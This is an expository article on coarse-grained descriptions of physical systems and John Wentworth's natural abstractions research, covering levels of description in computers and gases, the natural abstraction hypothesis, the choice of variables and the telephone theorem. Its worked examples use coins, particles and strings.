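# Coarse-grained descriptions and levels of abstraction in physical systems: how natural abstractions research builds and tests them

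## A computer described by electrons, voltages, bits and programs

A coarse-grained description of a physical system is a short summary used in place of the system's full state. Temperature, for example, is a single number that replaces the separate motions of perhaps 10^23 molecules. Physicists, engineers and programmers use such summaries nearly all the time, because nobody can measure or compute with the full state and the summary predicts about as well for most purposes. Statistical physicists can describe a gas this way with great precision, but there has been much less theory for chairs, cells and computer programs. Natural abstractions research is an attempt at a general theory. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, began it in 2019 and now continues it with David Lorell.

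The detailed state of a system is its low-level description, or *microstate*. The summary is the high-level description, or *macrostate*. A *query* is a question that someone wants the summary to answer.

### One machine at four levels

A computer is a convenient first case because people already describe the same machine at several levels. The lowest-level description lists where each electron is and how it moves (quantum mechanics complicates this wording but not the point). A gram of silicon holds about 3 × 10^23 electrons. In principle, one could use that list to predict anything about the chip, down to the heat coming off a single transistor, though no one has ever done so for a whole chip.

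An electrical engineer describes a chip using only the voltages at various points on it. A processor with billions of transistors still needs billions of voltages, but that list is more than a trillion times shorter than a list of its electrons. The engineer ignores the position and speed of every electron and the exact shapes of the wires, but can still predict how much current a resistor will carry (voltage equals current times resistance) and when a transistor will switch. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, explains why the engineer can ignore so much detail. The motion of molecules in one resistor affects molecules in distant parts of the circuit only through the resistor's simple overall behaviour, because noise in everything between them wipes out the rest. However, the voltages alone are not enough to predict when a wire will break because current has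 slowly dragged its atoms along.

A logic designer goes further and keeps only one bit per wire. On a chip with a one-volt supply, the designer might count anything below 0.3 volts as 0 and anything above 0.7 volts as 1, so 0.01 and 0.02 volts become the same state. A handful of transistors can then be described as a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. This description discards the exact voltages, and with them most of the information needed to calculate how hot the chip runs. The designer can still predict every later bit from the present bits and the inputs, provided that no voltage stays between 0.3 and 0.7 volts. These predictions occasionally fail, because a cosmic ray can flip a stored bit and the earlier bits contain no sign that it will.

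At the program level, a programmer types 4 + 3. In binary these numbers are 100 and 011. Every column holds one 1 and one 0, so nothing carries and the adder outputs 111, which is 7. The programmer ignores the binary code, the design of the adder, the place in memory and the make of the chip. The only remaining prediction is that a 7 will appear on the screen, which is true on any machine that runs the language correctly. The description no longer includes how long the sum takes or how much energy it uses.

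The second recurring example is a box of gas. Specifying the microstate of N particles takes about 6N numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its velocity. For a mole of helium, that is roughly 3.6 × 10^24 numbers. A physicist replaces them with the total energy E, the particle count N and the volume V. For a simple gas like helium, the pressure P follows from PV = 2E/3. With 3,740 joules in 25 litres, this gives ordinary atmospheric pressure, about 100,000 pascals, without using any facts about individual atoms.

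*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* uses chaos to explain why a gas can be described by just its energy, particle count and volume. Collisions amplify the smallest uncertainty about the atoms' positions and velocities until only the quantities that collisions leave unchanged, which are these three, remain predictable. A physicist who keeps only these quantities can't predict where a given atom will be a second later, but there was little chance of predicting that anyway.

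Engineers designed the chip so that bits would predict its behaviour well. Each gate pushes its output back towards zero volts or one volt, which stops small errors from piling up. The gas also has good summaries, although nobody designed it. If good summaries existed only in machines built to have them, there would be little to explain.

### Seven definitions

Most of the theory needs only a small stock of ideas from probability. Four fair coins are enough to illustrate the first few.

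A *coarse-graining map* is a function that assigns a macrostate to every microstate, with many microstates sharing the same macrostate. For example, if a microstate is the full record of four coin tosses, such as HTTH, then counting the heads maps the sixteen possible records to five macrostates, 0 to 4. HTTH and HHTT both map to 2.

A *probability distribution over microstates* gives each microstate a number for how likely it is, and the numbers add up to 1. Here each record gets 1/16. For a gas, the distribution usually reflects incomplete knowledge. Someone who knows only the energy, particle count and volume spreads the probability over all the microstates consistent with those values.

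*Entropy*, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures the uncertainty in a variable in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the variable's value. The full record of the coins has an entropy of 4 bits. The number of heads has an entropy of about 2.03 bits, so keeping only the count loses slightly less than half of the information.

*Mutual information* measures how much learning one variable reduces the uncertainty in another. It is defined as $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty in X and $H(X|Y)$ is the average uncertainty left after one learns Y. The first coin carries 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning the total number of heads reduces this to about 0.78 bits, so the mutual information between the first coin and the total is about 0.22 bits. The total gives little information about any particular coin, just as a gas's energy gives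 little information about any particular atom.

Two variables are *conditionally independent* if they are independent once a third is known. Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of two sorts of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and someone draws a coin without knowing which sort it is. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50%. If the first toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the second is 82%, because the first result is evidence about the coin's bias. But someone who already knows that the coin favours heads puts the chance for the second toss at 90%, whatever the first toss shows. The tosses are therefore independent given the bias Λ, or in symbols, $P(X_1, X_2|\Lambda) = P(X_1|\Lambda)\,P(X_2|\Lambda)$. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes the same point with a die of unknown bias and then applies it to gases, where the microstates of two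 well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium are approximately independent given the temperature.

A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of one variable that preserves all of its information about another. Formally, f(X) is sufficient for predicting Y when $P(Y|X) = P(Y|f(X))$. Someone who has tossed the coin from the drawer a hundred times needs only the number of heads, not their order, to predict the next toss. Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the target, Y. The number 7 is approximately a sufficient statistic of the adder's electrical state for predicting the screen, but a very poor one for predicting the chip's temperature.

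A *Markov chain* is a sequence of variables in which each one depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. An example is a random bit passed down a line of repeaters, each of which has a one in ten chance of flipping it. The third repeater receives only what the second sent. The mutual information between the original bit and each repeater's output starts at 1 bit before the first repeater, then falls to 0.53, 0.32 and 0.20 bits after the first, second and third. It can't rise further down the line, because no repeater can restore information that an earlier one lost.

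### Where the research comes from

The work grew out of a puzzle about agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, as a person is. Textbook theories of rationality let a reasoner hold an exact model of its environment. An embedded reasoner cannot, if only because the model would have to include the reasoner in full detail. It therefore needs models that describe the world in terms of objects like tables and chairs. It probably needs several, at different levels of accuracy, and some way of deciding when a simpler one is no longer accurate enough. Demski and Garrabrant thought that standard probabilistic reasoning does not account for this very well. The models do not correspond exactly, and a contradiction between two of them may be a harmless result of approximation or a sign that one needs revision.

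An online version of the chapter, *Embedded World-Models*, had appeared in 2018. In August 2019 Wentworth claimed that the difficulties of embedded agents mostly reduce to difficulties of abstraction. Wentworth's next posts included *What is Abstraction?*, from December 2019, and *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, from March 2020. The core proposal, already present in the second title, is to keep whatever information bears on things far away and drop the rest. The stated aim of Wentworth's sequence of posts *Abstraction 2020* is "a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency". The telephone theorem, a result about which information survives a long chain of noisy steps, followed in August 2021.

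Much of this existed only as informal blog posts until March 2023, when Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review. They wrote out proofs that Wentworth had sketched and were blunt about the gaps. The theorems mostly concerned infinite distances, whereas useful summaries work over finite ones, and nobody had run the large experiments that the theory was meant to make possible. Wentworth agreed about the infinite limits, and his 2025 theorems with Lorell address that complaint. These theorems concern when one agent's concepts must translate into another's, and they tolerate a stated amount of error. The field remains tiny, with between one and ten full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*.

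### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's hypothesis, in its 2021 form, joins two claims that can come apart.

One claim, about the physical world, is that for most systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gave the example of a water bottle. It contains roughly a mole of particles, yet about six numbers describe its position and orientation, with a few more if the lid can open. One could test this claim without involving any mind, by simulating a system in detail and finding out how many numbers its distant effects depend on.

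The other claim is that a wide variety of minds, human or artificial, will come to use roughly the same summaries. This does not follow from the first claim, because there might be many equally compact summaries of the world, and different minds might settle on different ones. Minds could also agree for reasons other than the structure of the world, such as similar brains or shared training data.

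Wentworth's favourite evidence for convergence is the way babies learn words. On a rough count, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, so a learner with no prior leanings would need around 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures to find the right one, while a baby needs one or two. This is strong evidence that babies begin with firm expectations about what sort of thing a word can refer to, but weaker evidence that those expectations reflect the physical world, because the parent and the child have the same kind of brain. Neural networks are better evidence of that, and Wentworth and Lorell cite the human-recognisable concepts that researchers have found inside them and the success of merging separate networks into one. However, *An Ontology of Representations* argues that the networks may be converging only on the world as human instruments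 and theories present it.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, care about this because people want things concerning trees, cars and other people, and nobody knows how to define those in terms of particles. If AI systems learn the same concepts on their own, a designer can hope to point to a concept the system already has. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity, would gain a precise idea of what to look for. *The Plan 2025 Update* restates Wentworth's aim of understanding agency and abstraction well enough that interpretability works and keeps working on new systems. One commenter replied that the hypothesis may fail where it matters most for alignment, because concepts like love and humour could depend on the architecture of the human mind.

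### What to ask of a coarse description

Bits are clearly a good description of a processor, and the summed voltage of every seventh transistor is clearly a bad one. To explain why, we have to answer several questions, starting with which variables and queries to consider. The other questions have no definite answers until those are fixed.

1. Which variables make up the low-level description, and which queries must the summary answer?
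2. What information about one part of the system still matters far away, after noise has wiped out the rest?
3. Can one read the summary off each part of the system separately, and does it account for everything that the parts have in common?
4. Can one predict the summary's future from its own past, without going back to the microstate?
5. If someone reaches in and changes the system, by forcing a wire to 1 for instance, do the high-level predictions still come out right?
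6. How much information has gone, and for which queries does the loss matter?
7. Where there are several levels, as in the computer, how do they fit together?
8. Would an observer with different instruments, or different aims, have ended up with the same summary?

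## Choosing the low-level variables and the questions

Wentworth's first definition of abstraction has two inputs, a low-level model of a system and a set of queries about it. The low-level model consists of the system's variables, the way they interact, and a probability distribution for whatever the modeller does not know about them. The output is a high-level model that keeps exactly the information bearing on the queries. Writing $M_L$ and $M_H$ for the two models and Q for the set of queries, the requirement is

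$$P(q|M_H) = P(q|M_L) \quad \text{for every query } q \text{ in } Q,$$

with $M_H$ as small as possible. The list of probabilities $P(q|M_L)$, with one entry per query, always meets both conditions.

The drawer of biased coins shows why. Someone draws a coin, biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and tosses it three times. The only query is whether the fourth toss will land heads. The three tosses have eight possible records but give only four possible answers: 10.1% after no heads, 18% after one, 82% after two and 89.9% after three. HHT, HTH and THH all give 82%, so treating them as one state loses nothing relevant to the query. HHT and HTT give different answers, so a summary that merged them would be wrong about at least one. The four percentages form a minimal summary because they can be calculated from any other adequate summary. The probability distribution matters too. If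 every coin in the drawer favoured heads, the answer would be 90% after any record, so the summary would not need to include any information about the tosses.

For the box of helium, the queries are about combinations of macroscopic measurements, such as whether the pressure is above 90,000 pascals and the temperature below 310 kelvin. Near equilibrium, the energy, particle count and volume determine the answers to all such queries, so these three numbers can replace an endless list of answers. For a mole of helium at atmospheric pressure in 25 litres, they give a temperature of about 300 kelvin, so the answer to the example query is almost certainly yes.

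Different questions about the same gas require different summaries. If the only questions are about pressure, the energy per litre is enough, so 3,740 joules in 25 litres can be treated as the same state as 7,480 joules in 50 litres. Recording which half of the box each atom is in takes another 6 × 10^23 bits, one per atom.

A street map fits the definition in much the same way. The low-level model is the physical city. The queries are things like whether the Metropolitan Museum is less than a mile from the Hudson, or whether the shortest walk from Times Square to Central Park starts along Broadway. The map leaves out potholes, water mains and shopfronts because these answers don't depend on them. In a city with 10,000 crossings there are about 50 million pairs of crossings, and so 50 million distances to ask about. If the streets form a grid, all of these follow from the lengths of about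 20,000 stretches between neighbouring crossings. The map is therefore far more compact than the list of answers, though it contains the same information. (A paper map is not strictly minimal, since it also includes the position of every atom in the paper.)

### If the queries come afterwards

Wentworth pointed out a problem with this definition when he proposed it. Suppose someone tells a friend, "I'm going to play tennis." The friend can now predict that the speaker will soon be holding a racket and probably won't answer the phone. The set of queries here is hard to specify except as everything whose probability changes when the friend hears the sentence, and with that set, the sentence is a good summary by construction.

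Any summary can pass in this way if people may choose the queries after seeing it. The summed voltage of every seventh transistor is a very poor description of a processor, but it is a perfect and minimal one for the query "what is the summed voltage of every seventh transistor?" More generally, take any function f of the microstate X and let the queries be "is f(X) equal to v?" for each possible value v. The microstate settles each query with probability 0 or 1, and the list of answers contains the same information as f(X).

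Engineers avoid the problem by choosing the queries first. A logic designer wants to predict later bits, so a summary that can't do this is bad even if it answers other queries well. This works, but it makes the summary depend on somebody's purpose. Wentworth wanted a rule that would supply the queries without relying on a purpose, and proposed asking about everything far away. Under this rule, the summary of a part X must preserve all the information X gives about any other part Y that lies outside a noisy neighbourhood Z around X. Nobody has to list the queries individually, but someone still has to divide the system into parts before X, Y and Z can be defined.

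### Two particles described in two ways

Chan, Lang and Jenner objected in their 2023 review that every version of the theory takes its list of variables as given, and that a different list can completely change the result. Their example has two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero.

For example, let s be a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The positions are $x_1 = s + n_1$ and $x_2 = s + n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the particles are either both close to +1 or both close to −1. Either position reveals the sign with almost no chance of error, because the noise would have to reach ten standard deviations to mislead. Once the sign is known, neither position gives any more information about the other, so their mutual information is almost exactly 1 bit.

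Now describe the same particles by their centre of mass and their separation. For equal masses these are

$$c = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} = s + \frac{n_1 + n_2}{2}, \qquad d = x_2 - x_1 = n_2 - n_1.$$

The sign cancels out of d. The noise in c is also independent of d, because $n_1 + n_2$ and $n_2 - n_1$ are jointly Gaussian with covariance $\text{Var}(n_2) - \text{Var}(n_1) = 0$. So c and d share no information. Together they still determine both positions, which are $c - d/2$ and $c + d/2$. For example, if the positions are 1.08 and 0.95, then c is 1.015 and d is −0.13, and the two formulas return 1.08 and 0.95.

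The sign is still there, but now only c depends on it. A method that looks for what the variables have in common finds the sign in the first description and nothing in the second. Here c and d share exactly zero bits because the particles have equal noise, but the same problem can arise with unequal noise. If the second particle has noise of 0.2 instead, c and d share about 0.3 bits, and counting the less noisy particle four times as heavily in the average brings this back to zero.

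Whether the parts of a physical system are correlated can depend on how the system is divided. *The Hydrogen Atom as an Entangled Electron-Proton System* considers two divisions of the atom, both used in textbooks. The centre of mass and the relative position are uncorrelated, but the electron and the proton are entangled, meaning that neither particle has a complete quantum state of its own.

### The appeal to locality

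Wentworth replied that physical locality gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into variables. Influences pass from each place to its neighbours, so each variable should describe one small patch of space and time. It makes little sense for a variable to mix the states of five widely separated patches, and no evolving creature's senses would mix them that way by default.

This still leaves many ways to describe each patch, but Wentworth argued that the choice among them makes no difference. Suppose that someone replaces $x_1$ with its cube and records $x_2$ in inches. The cube is calculated from $x_1$ alone, and $x_1$ can be recovered by taking the cube root, so both contain the same information about $x_2$. Converting $x_2$ to inches is also reversible, so the two particles still share 1 bit.

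Work in quantum physics gives this view some support. In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) asked whether one could work out a system's natural parts from its Hamiltonian, the operator that determines its possible energies and how it evolves. They counted a division as local if only a few combinations of parts interact directly. Like Wentworth, they ignored any re-description within a single part. A randomly chosen Hamiltonian usually has no local division, but they argued that almost all Hamiltonians that have a local division have only one. Their proof needs at least one example of a system with a unique division, which they found numerically for small chains of two-level systems. They conjecture that the result holds for larger ones.

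Jenner was not persuaded by Wentworth's reply. Physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which seems reasonable even though the centre of mass involves every particle. Jenner also doubted that one could allow local changes of variables while forbidding global ones, because many local changes add up to a global one. For example, in a row of N particles, one can replace the second position with the sum of the first two, then add this sum to the third position, and so on down the row. Each step involves only two neighbours and is easy to undo. After N − 1 steps the last variable is the sum of all the positions, which is N times the centre of mass if the masses are equal.

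Cotler and colleagues discuss a similar case in physics, the Ising chain, which is a row of tiny quantum magnets that each interact with the next. One can describe it by the magnets themselves, or by a new set of variables that includes whether each neighbouring pair agrees. Some of the new variables are products running from the start of the chain to a given magnet, so they are highly non-local in terms of the old ones. But the new variables also interact only with their neighbours, so we can't choose between the two descriptions by asking which has local interactions. If Cotler and colleagues are right, such cases are rare, but the Ising chain is one of the most studied models in physics.

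Some physicists hope to derive the parts of the world from its quantum state and Hamiltonian alone, without assuming space. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, argues that this is impossible. The transformation that carries the state at noon to the state at one o'clock leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged. A rule whose only inputs are the state and the Hamiltonian therefore cannot distinguish the two times, so the parts it picks out will be entangled to the same degree at both, whereas the entanglement between real parts changes over time. One could fix the parts at a chosen moment, but that amounts to putting them in by hand. Stoica was answering Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio, who had offered a construction as a counterexample, and the question is still disputed. Wentworth does not need to settle it, since a theory of abstraction can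 take space as an observed fact.

### The comparison with quantum branches

In a comment on the review, the physicist Jess Riedel said that people who study branches of the quantum wavefunction face a similar problem. The wavefunction is the complete quantum state of a system, and branches are components of it. After a measurement, for example, a laboratory's wavefunction has one branch in which the detector clicked and another in which it didn't. To find branches in general, one needs to know which variables to look at. Riedel and several others use spatial locality to choose them. Their branches should stay the same under any operation on a single patch of space, but not under operations that mix patches. This is very close to Wentworth's position.

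Riedel (2016), in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, assumed only that the system consists of sites in space, and looked for facts recorded in several separate regions. A detector reading is such a fact, because the circuits, the light from the display and the brains of the people watching all contain records of it. Locality helps a lot but isn't enough, because two facts that quantum mechanics does not allow to be definite together can each have any number of records. In the known examples, the records of one fact extend across the records of the other.

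To exclude these cases, Riedel chose a length ℓ and counted only facts with records in at least three regions, each small enough to fit in a sphere of radius ℓ and at least ℓ from the others. All such facts are compatible, and together they define a unique set of branches. An approach like this has to choose some scale, because an enlarged copy of the same arrangement of regions could always hold incompatible records. Riedel considers the unexplained length an important weakness of the result.

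The difficulty remains in two newer proposals that also assume nothing but locality, which Riedel (2025) examines in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*. Weingarten's proposal gives a unique answer only after someone sets a free parameter that behaves like a volume. Taylor and McCulloch work on a lattice with a fixed spacing, and their definition allows several incompatible sets of branches at once. Physicists ordinarily describe large systems with variables chosen for the objects present, and the right variables change as those objects form and break apart. Riedel finds "no systematic prescription for picking variables and degree of coarse-graining", and experts make these choices case by case.

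The analogy is not exact. A coarse description of a gas needs a length scale to separate short-range correlations between neighbouring atoms from the correlations that the summary should explain. It doesn't need one to keep its facts compatible, because classical facts never conflict in the way that quantum ones can.

Wentworth seems to be right that locality rules out wild mixtures of distant patches, and is clearly right that re-describing a single patch is harmless. Wentworth could also answer the centre-of-mass example. If one starts with the positions of a chair's atoms, every part of the chair gives information about its overall position. The centre of mass would then be part of the high-level description, and physicists who start from it would already have done the summarising. This answer is plausible for chairs and for the two particles, where c is little more than the shared sign.

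But it is not yet a theorem, because nobody has stated precisely which descriptions count as local enough. Jenner's row of small steps shows that this may be hard. One could limit the number of steps, but the limit would be another length scale. Locality also helps little when the parts have no positions in space, such as when each part is a group of a thousand dogs and the summary is the general properties of dogs. The newer theorems do not remove the dependence either, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents make the same predictions about the same observables.

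### Chunks, gaps and duplicates

Someone has to choose how large the parts should be. Cubes 10 nanometres across in the box of helium contain about 24 atoms each, and an estimate of the temperature from the motion of 24 atoms is typically off by about 17%. A cube one micrometre across contains about 24 million atoms and gives the temperature to within about 0.02%. The larger cubes are much better if the summary has to be recoverable from each part alone, a condition known as redundancy. But parts can also be too large. In a room with a radiator at one end, treating the whole room as one part hides the temperature difference between the two ends.

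No single chunk size works for every system. A single atom carries almost no information about whether it came from a dog or a cat, but a strand of DNA or a large piece of the body is enough to tell. In a precisely engineered nanomachine, there may be no small piece that shows what the whole machine is doing, because the position of one arm is consistent with several tasks. Wentworth has acknowledged that the theory does not yet handle such cases well.

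The modeller must also decide which pairs of parts count as far apart. Each part $X_i$ gets a set $Z_i$ of nearby variables, and two parts are far apart if neither overlaps the other or the other's nearby set. This choice should reflect how much noise lies between the parts, which physical distance can misrepresent. Two ends of a good cable may be metres apart and still carry nearly the same signal, while two transistors a micrometre apart may have exact voltages that are almost unrelated. Too small a gap forces the summary to include local detail relevant only to nearby parts, while too large a gap may leave nothing to summarise. Chan, Lang and Jenner use the example of a rotating gear, whose speed matters to someone a few feet away but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy.

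Copying or merging variables can change the result even when the physical system stays the same. For example, four independent fair coins share no information, but if an experimenter enters the first coin twice, the data contain two variables that share a full bit. Enough such duplicates would make all the information look shared. One remedy is to count information as shared only if it remains when several variables are dropped or redrawn together. Jenner warned that this may not be enough in a finite system, where changing the description of a few variables can still alter what remains.

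Merging variables can destroy or create shared information. If the two particles' positions become one variable, their common sign is no longer shared with anything. To see how merging can create shared information, suppose there are two fair random bits and a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Any two of these bits are independent, so their mutual information is 0. But if the first two become a single variable, that variable determines the third bit, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit.

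Measuring how many numbers connect the parts helps to assess a choice of variables. In the slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth lists the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure how strongly variables vary together along each independent direction. They begin with 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001, so a very short summary captures nearly all of the covariance. This is encouraging, but covariance would miss the dependence among the three bits, since each pair has a covariance of zero.

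A more demanding check is to divide the system differently and see whether the summary stays the same. Near equilibrium, cubes and slabs of helium give the same temperature, and so do chunks from opposite ends of the box. If halving the chunks or moving their edges changes the summary, the modeller should report the choice of chunks along with the result.

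## Finding the information that survives at a distance

Wentworth's second definition of abstraction turns the rule about far-away queries into an equation. A part X affects a distant part Y only through the noisy neighbourhood Z, which wipes out most of the detail in X. A summary f(X) that is much shorter than X can therefore satisfy

$$P(Y|X) = P(Y|f(X))$$

for every Y that doesn't overlap X or Z. In other words, f(X) is a sufficient statistic of X for predicting whatever is far away.

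An astronomer predicting the Sun's path through the galaxy treats other stars this way. A star contains around 10^57 atoms, but the astronomer needs only seven numbers, which give its mass, the position of its centre of mass and its momentum. A bulge at the middle of a Sun-sized star would change its pull at a distance of four light years by less than one part in 10^15, which is far too small to matter compared with the pull of unmapped gas clouds.

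Some fine detail survives over long distances. Light from a star ten light years away arrives with its colours almost intact, and a photograph can preserve them for another century. Space and the photograph add very little noise, so the colours belong in the summary. A function in a computer program hides its internal details without any noise, because the rest of the program interacts with it only through its inputs and outputs. Z is therefore empty, and the summary is exact.

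The definition extends to many parts at once. Call the parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and their summaries $H_i = f_i(X_i)$. If each summary keeps everything in its part that bears on distant parts, then parts that are far from one another are independent given their summaries:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n|H_1, \dots, H_n) = \prod_i P(X_i|H_i).$$

For two parts, the proof starts from the fact that $H_1$ contains all the information in $X_1$ about $X_2$, so $P(X_1, X_2) = P(X_1)\,P(X_2|H_1)$. Because $H_1$ is a function of $X_1$, the first factor equals $P(H_1)\,P(X_1|H_1)$. Because $H_2$ is a function of $X_2$, the second equals $P(H_2|H_1)\,P(X_2|H_1, H_2)$. $H_2$ also contains all the information in $X_2$ about $X_1$, so given $H_2$, $H_1$ adds no information about $X_2$, and the last term equals $P(X_2|H_2)$. The product is therefore $P(H_1, H_2)\,P(X_1|H_1)\,P(X_2|H_2)$, and dividing by $P(H_1, H_2)$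 gives the result.

For example, suppose two distant wires on a chip carry the same bit. A reading of 0.93 volts on one wire makes it likely that the other is also near one volt, but only because the reading shows that the bit is 1. An engineer who already knows the bit learns nothing about the second voltage from the first.

### The telephone theorem

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line. The words usually end up scrambled, but the last player can often guess the length of the original message because each player preserves it fairly reliably. Wentworth's telephone theorem applies the same idea to the physical world.

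Let $M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots$ be a Markov chain, where $M_0$ is the original message and $M_n$ is what the nth player hears. Define

$$f_n(M_n) = P(M_0|M_n).$$

Here $f_n(M_n)$ is the list of probabilities that someone who has heard only $M_n$ should give to each possible original message $M_0$. It contains all the information in $M_n$ about $M_0$. According to the theorem, $f_n(M_n)$ and $f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$ become equal as $n$ grows.

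The proof starts from the fact that no message can contain more information about the original than the message before it does. The mutual information $I(M_0;M_n)$ therefore never rises as $n$ increases. It also can't fall below zero, so if it starts out finite, it must level off, with the loss at each step shrinking towards zero.

That loss has a useful form:

$$I(M_0;M_n) - I(M_0;M_{n+1}) = I(M_0;M_n|M_{n+1}).$$

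To see why, consider how much information $M_n$ and $M_{n+1}$ together carry about $M_0$. Because $M_{n+1}$ depends on $M_0$ only through $M_n$, it adds nothing to $M_n$, and the total is $I(M_0;M_n)$. The total also equals the information from $M_{n+1}$, $I(M_0;M_{n+1})$, plus whatever $M_n$ adds to it, $I(M_0;M_n|M_{n+1})$. Therefore $I(M_0;M_n) = I(M_0;M_{n+1}) + I(M_0;M_n|M_{n+1})$.

Far down the line the loss is nearly zero, so $M_n$ adds almost nothing for someone who has $M_{n+1}$. In symbols, $P(M_0|M_n, M_{n+1}) \approx P(M_0|M_{n+1})$. But $M_{n+1}$ never adds anything to $M_n$, so the left-hand side is also equal to $P(M_0|M_n)$. Therefore

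$$f_n(M_n) = P(M_0|M_n) \approx P(M_0|M_{n+1}) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}).$$

Wentworth calls an exact equation of this kind a deterministic constraint, because a quantity calculated from one message fixes a quantity calculated from the next. Conversely, if such a constraint holds exactly and each message carries information about $M_0$ only through the constrained quantity, the step loses none of that information.

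Suppose, for example, each message is two fair bits, and every player copies the first bit perfectly but flips the second with probability 0.1. The message's information about the original starts at 2 bits, falls to 1.53 after one player and is about 1.0001 after twenty. Someone who hears the twentieth message is certain of the original first bit but only 50.6% confident that the second is right. By then, messages that differ only in the second bit give almost the same $f_n$, and as more players are added, $f_n$ comes to depend only on the first bit.

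In a physical system, the messages are nested layers. Each layer has to be a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once you know the layer's state, examining the inside tells you nothing more about the outside. For a toaster and a thermometer a metre away, the layers are shells of air around the toaster. Small, unpredictable air currents destroy information on the way out. The air also gets cooler, but one can predict that cooling and correct for it, so it doesn't count as noise.

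The layers can also be moments in time. For the box of helium, let $M_n$ be the complete microstate at the nth moment. Energy, particle count and volume are the same at every moment, so they are deterministic constraints, and their values remain useful for predictions indefinitely. Any other constraint would also belong on the list, such as the gas's angular momentum, which would stay the same in a perfectly smooth spherical container.

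If the box is perfectly isolated and the atoms follow exact classical laws, however, each snapshot determines all the others. The chain loses no information, so the theorem doesn't justify dropping even one atom from the description. The description can be reduced to the energy, particle count and volume only when there is some noise, or when nobody can measure the starting positions exactly.

### Strings that copy one another

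The constraint doesn't have to be exact at any finite step. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then throws the original away. They cut two copies of each new piece, throw away the pieces they copied, and repeat the process. Each cut has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ.

After n rounds there are $2^n$ strings, none of which exactly matches the piece that it was cut from. The average length is nevertheless a good record. The errors in round k come from $2^k$ independent cuts, so they add a variance of $\sigma^2/2^k$ to the average. Summing over the rounds gives

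$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2^n}\right) = \sigma^2\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right).$$

The total error in the average therefore never exceeds σ, however many rounds there are. If σ is one millimetre, a single string in round ten is typically off by 3.2 millimetres, while the average of all 1,024 strings is off by just under one. The average changes by only about 0.02 millimetres in the next round. In a single line of copies, the error would grow without limit, reaching ten millimetres after 100 copies and 100 millimetres after 10,000.

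So the average length is the constraint, although two successive averages are almost never exactly equal. Chan, Lang and Jenner warned that readers easily miss this. "Deterministic in the limit" means that the two values get closer together, even though the probability that they are exactly equal can be zero at every step. Wentworth suspects that every constraint that appears only in the limit comes from averaging out independent noise, but has not proved it.

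### How chaos erases detail

Billiard balls illustrate where the noise in a gas comes from. Suppose a player aims to hit a ball straight along a line of frictionless balls, each 57 millimetres across, with their centres 57 centimetres apart. If the angle is slightly wrong, the first ball strikes the second off-centre and sends it away with a larger angular error. For small errors, each collision multiplies the error by ten, the ratio of the spacing to the ball's diameter.

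After fifty collisions, the error is 10^50 times larger. To predict the direction of the last ball, the player would need to know the first angle to about fifty decimal places. Two lines that diverge by 10^-50 radians would be only about 10^-23 metres apart after crossing the observable universe, far less than the width of a proton. A helium atom at room temperature and pressure goes through fifty collisions in less than ten nanoseconds.

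An error in the total energy, by contrast, stays the same size, because collisions move energy between balls without changing the total. Someone who knows the energy to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% after any number of collisions.

In a chaotic system, errors grow while the range of possible positions or angles stays the same. Growing errors alone don't make a system chaotic. If a biologist counts 1,000 cells with an error of 1%, and the cells double every hour, the error grows from 10 cells to 10,240 in ten hours. The population grows just as fast, so the estimate is still good to 1%.

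A simple rule shows this. It multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the whole-number part, so 0.31415 becomes 0.1415. Each step brings the next digit to the front, so someone who knows only the first fifty digits of the starting number knows nothing about the result after fifty steps. The rule destroys the digits it drops, whereas the colliding balls destroy no information, because one could in principle run their motion backwards. But what someone knew about the leading digits of the balls' positions becomes knowledge of how the leading digits relate to digits too far back for anyone to measure. Similarly, someone who hears only that two hidden coins match has one bit of information about the pair and none about either coin.

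Uncertainty about the surroundings can also erase detail without chaotic amplification, as with the two coins. Wentworth also mentions pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random input into a long output. The information remains, but under standard assumptions no efficient computation can recover it.

### Insensitive functions

Wentworth later gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on chaos. It uses a function with a million input bits and one output bit, where a fair coin toss fixes the output for each possible input. Suppose someone knows the function and all but fifty of the input bits. There are $2^{50}$ ways to fill in the missing bits, and the outputs for these are independent coin tosses, so almost exactly half are 1. On average, the known bits give only about 6 × 10^-16 bits of information about the output. If ten bits were missing instead of fifty, the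 known bits would still give only about 0.0007 bits.

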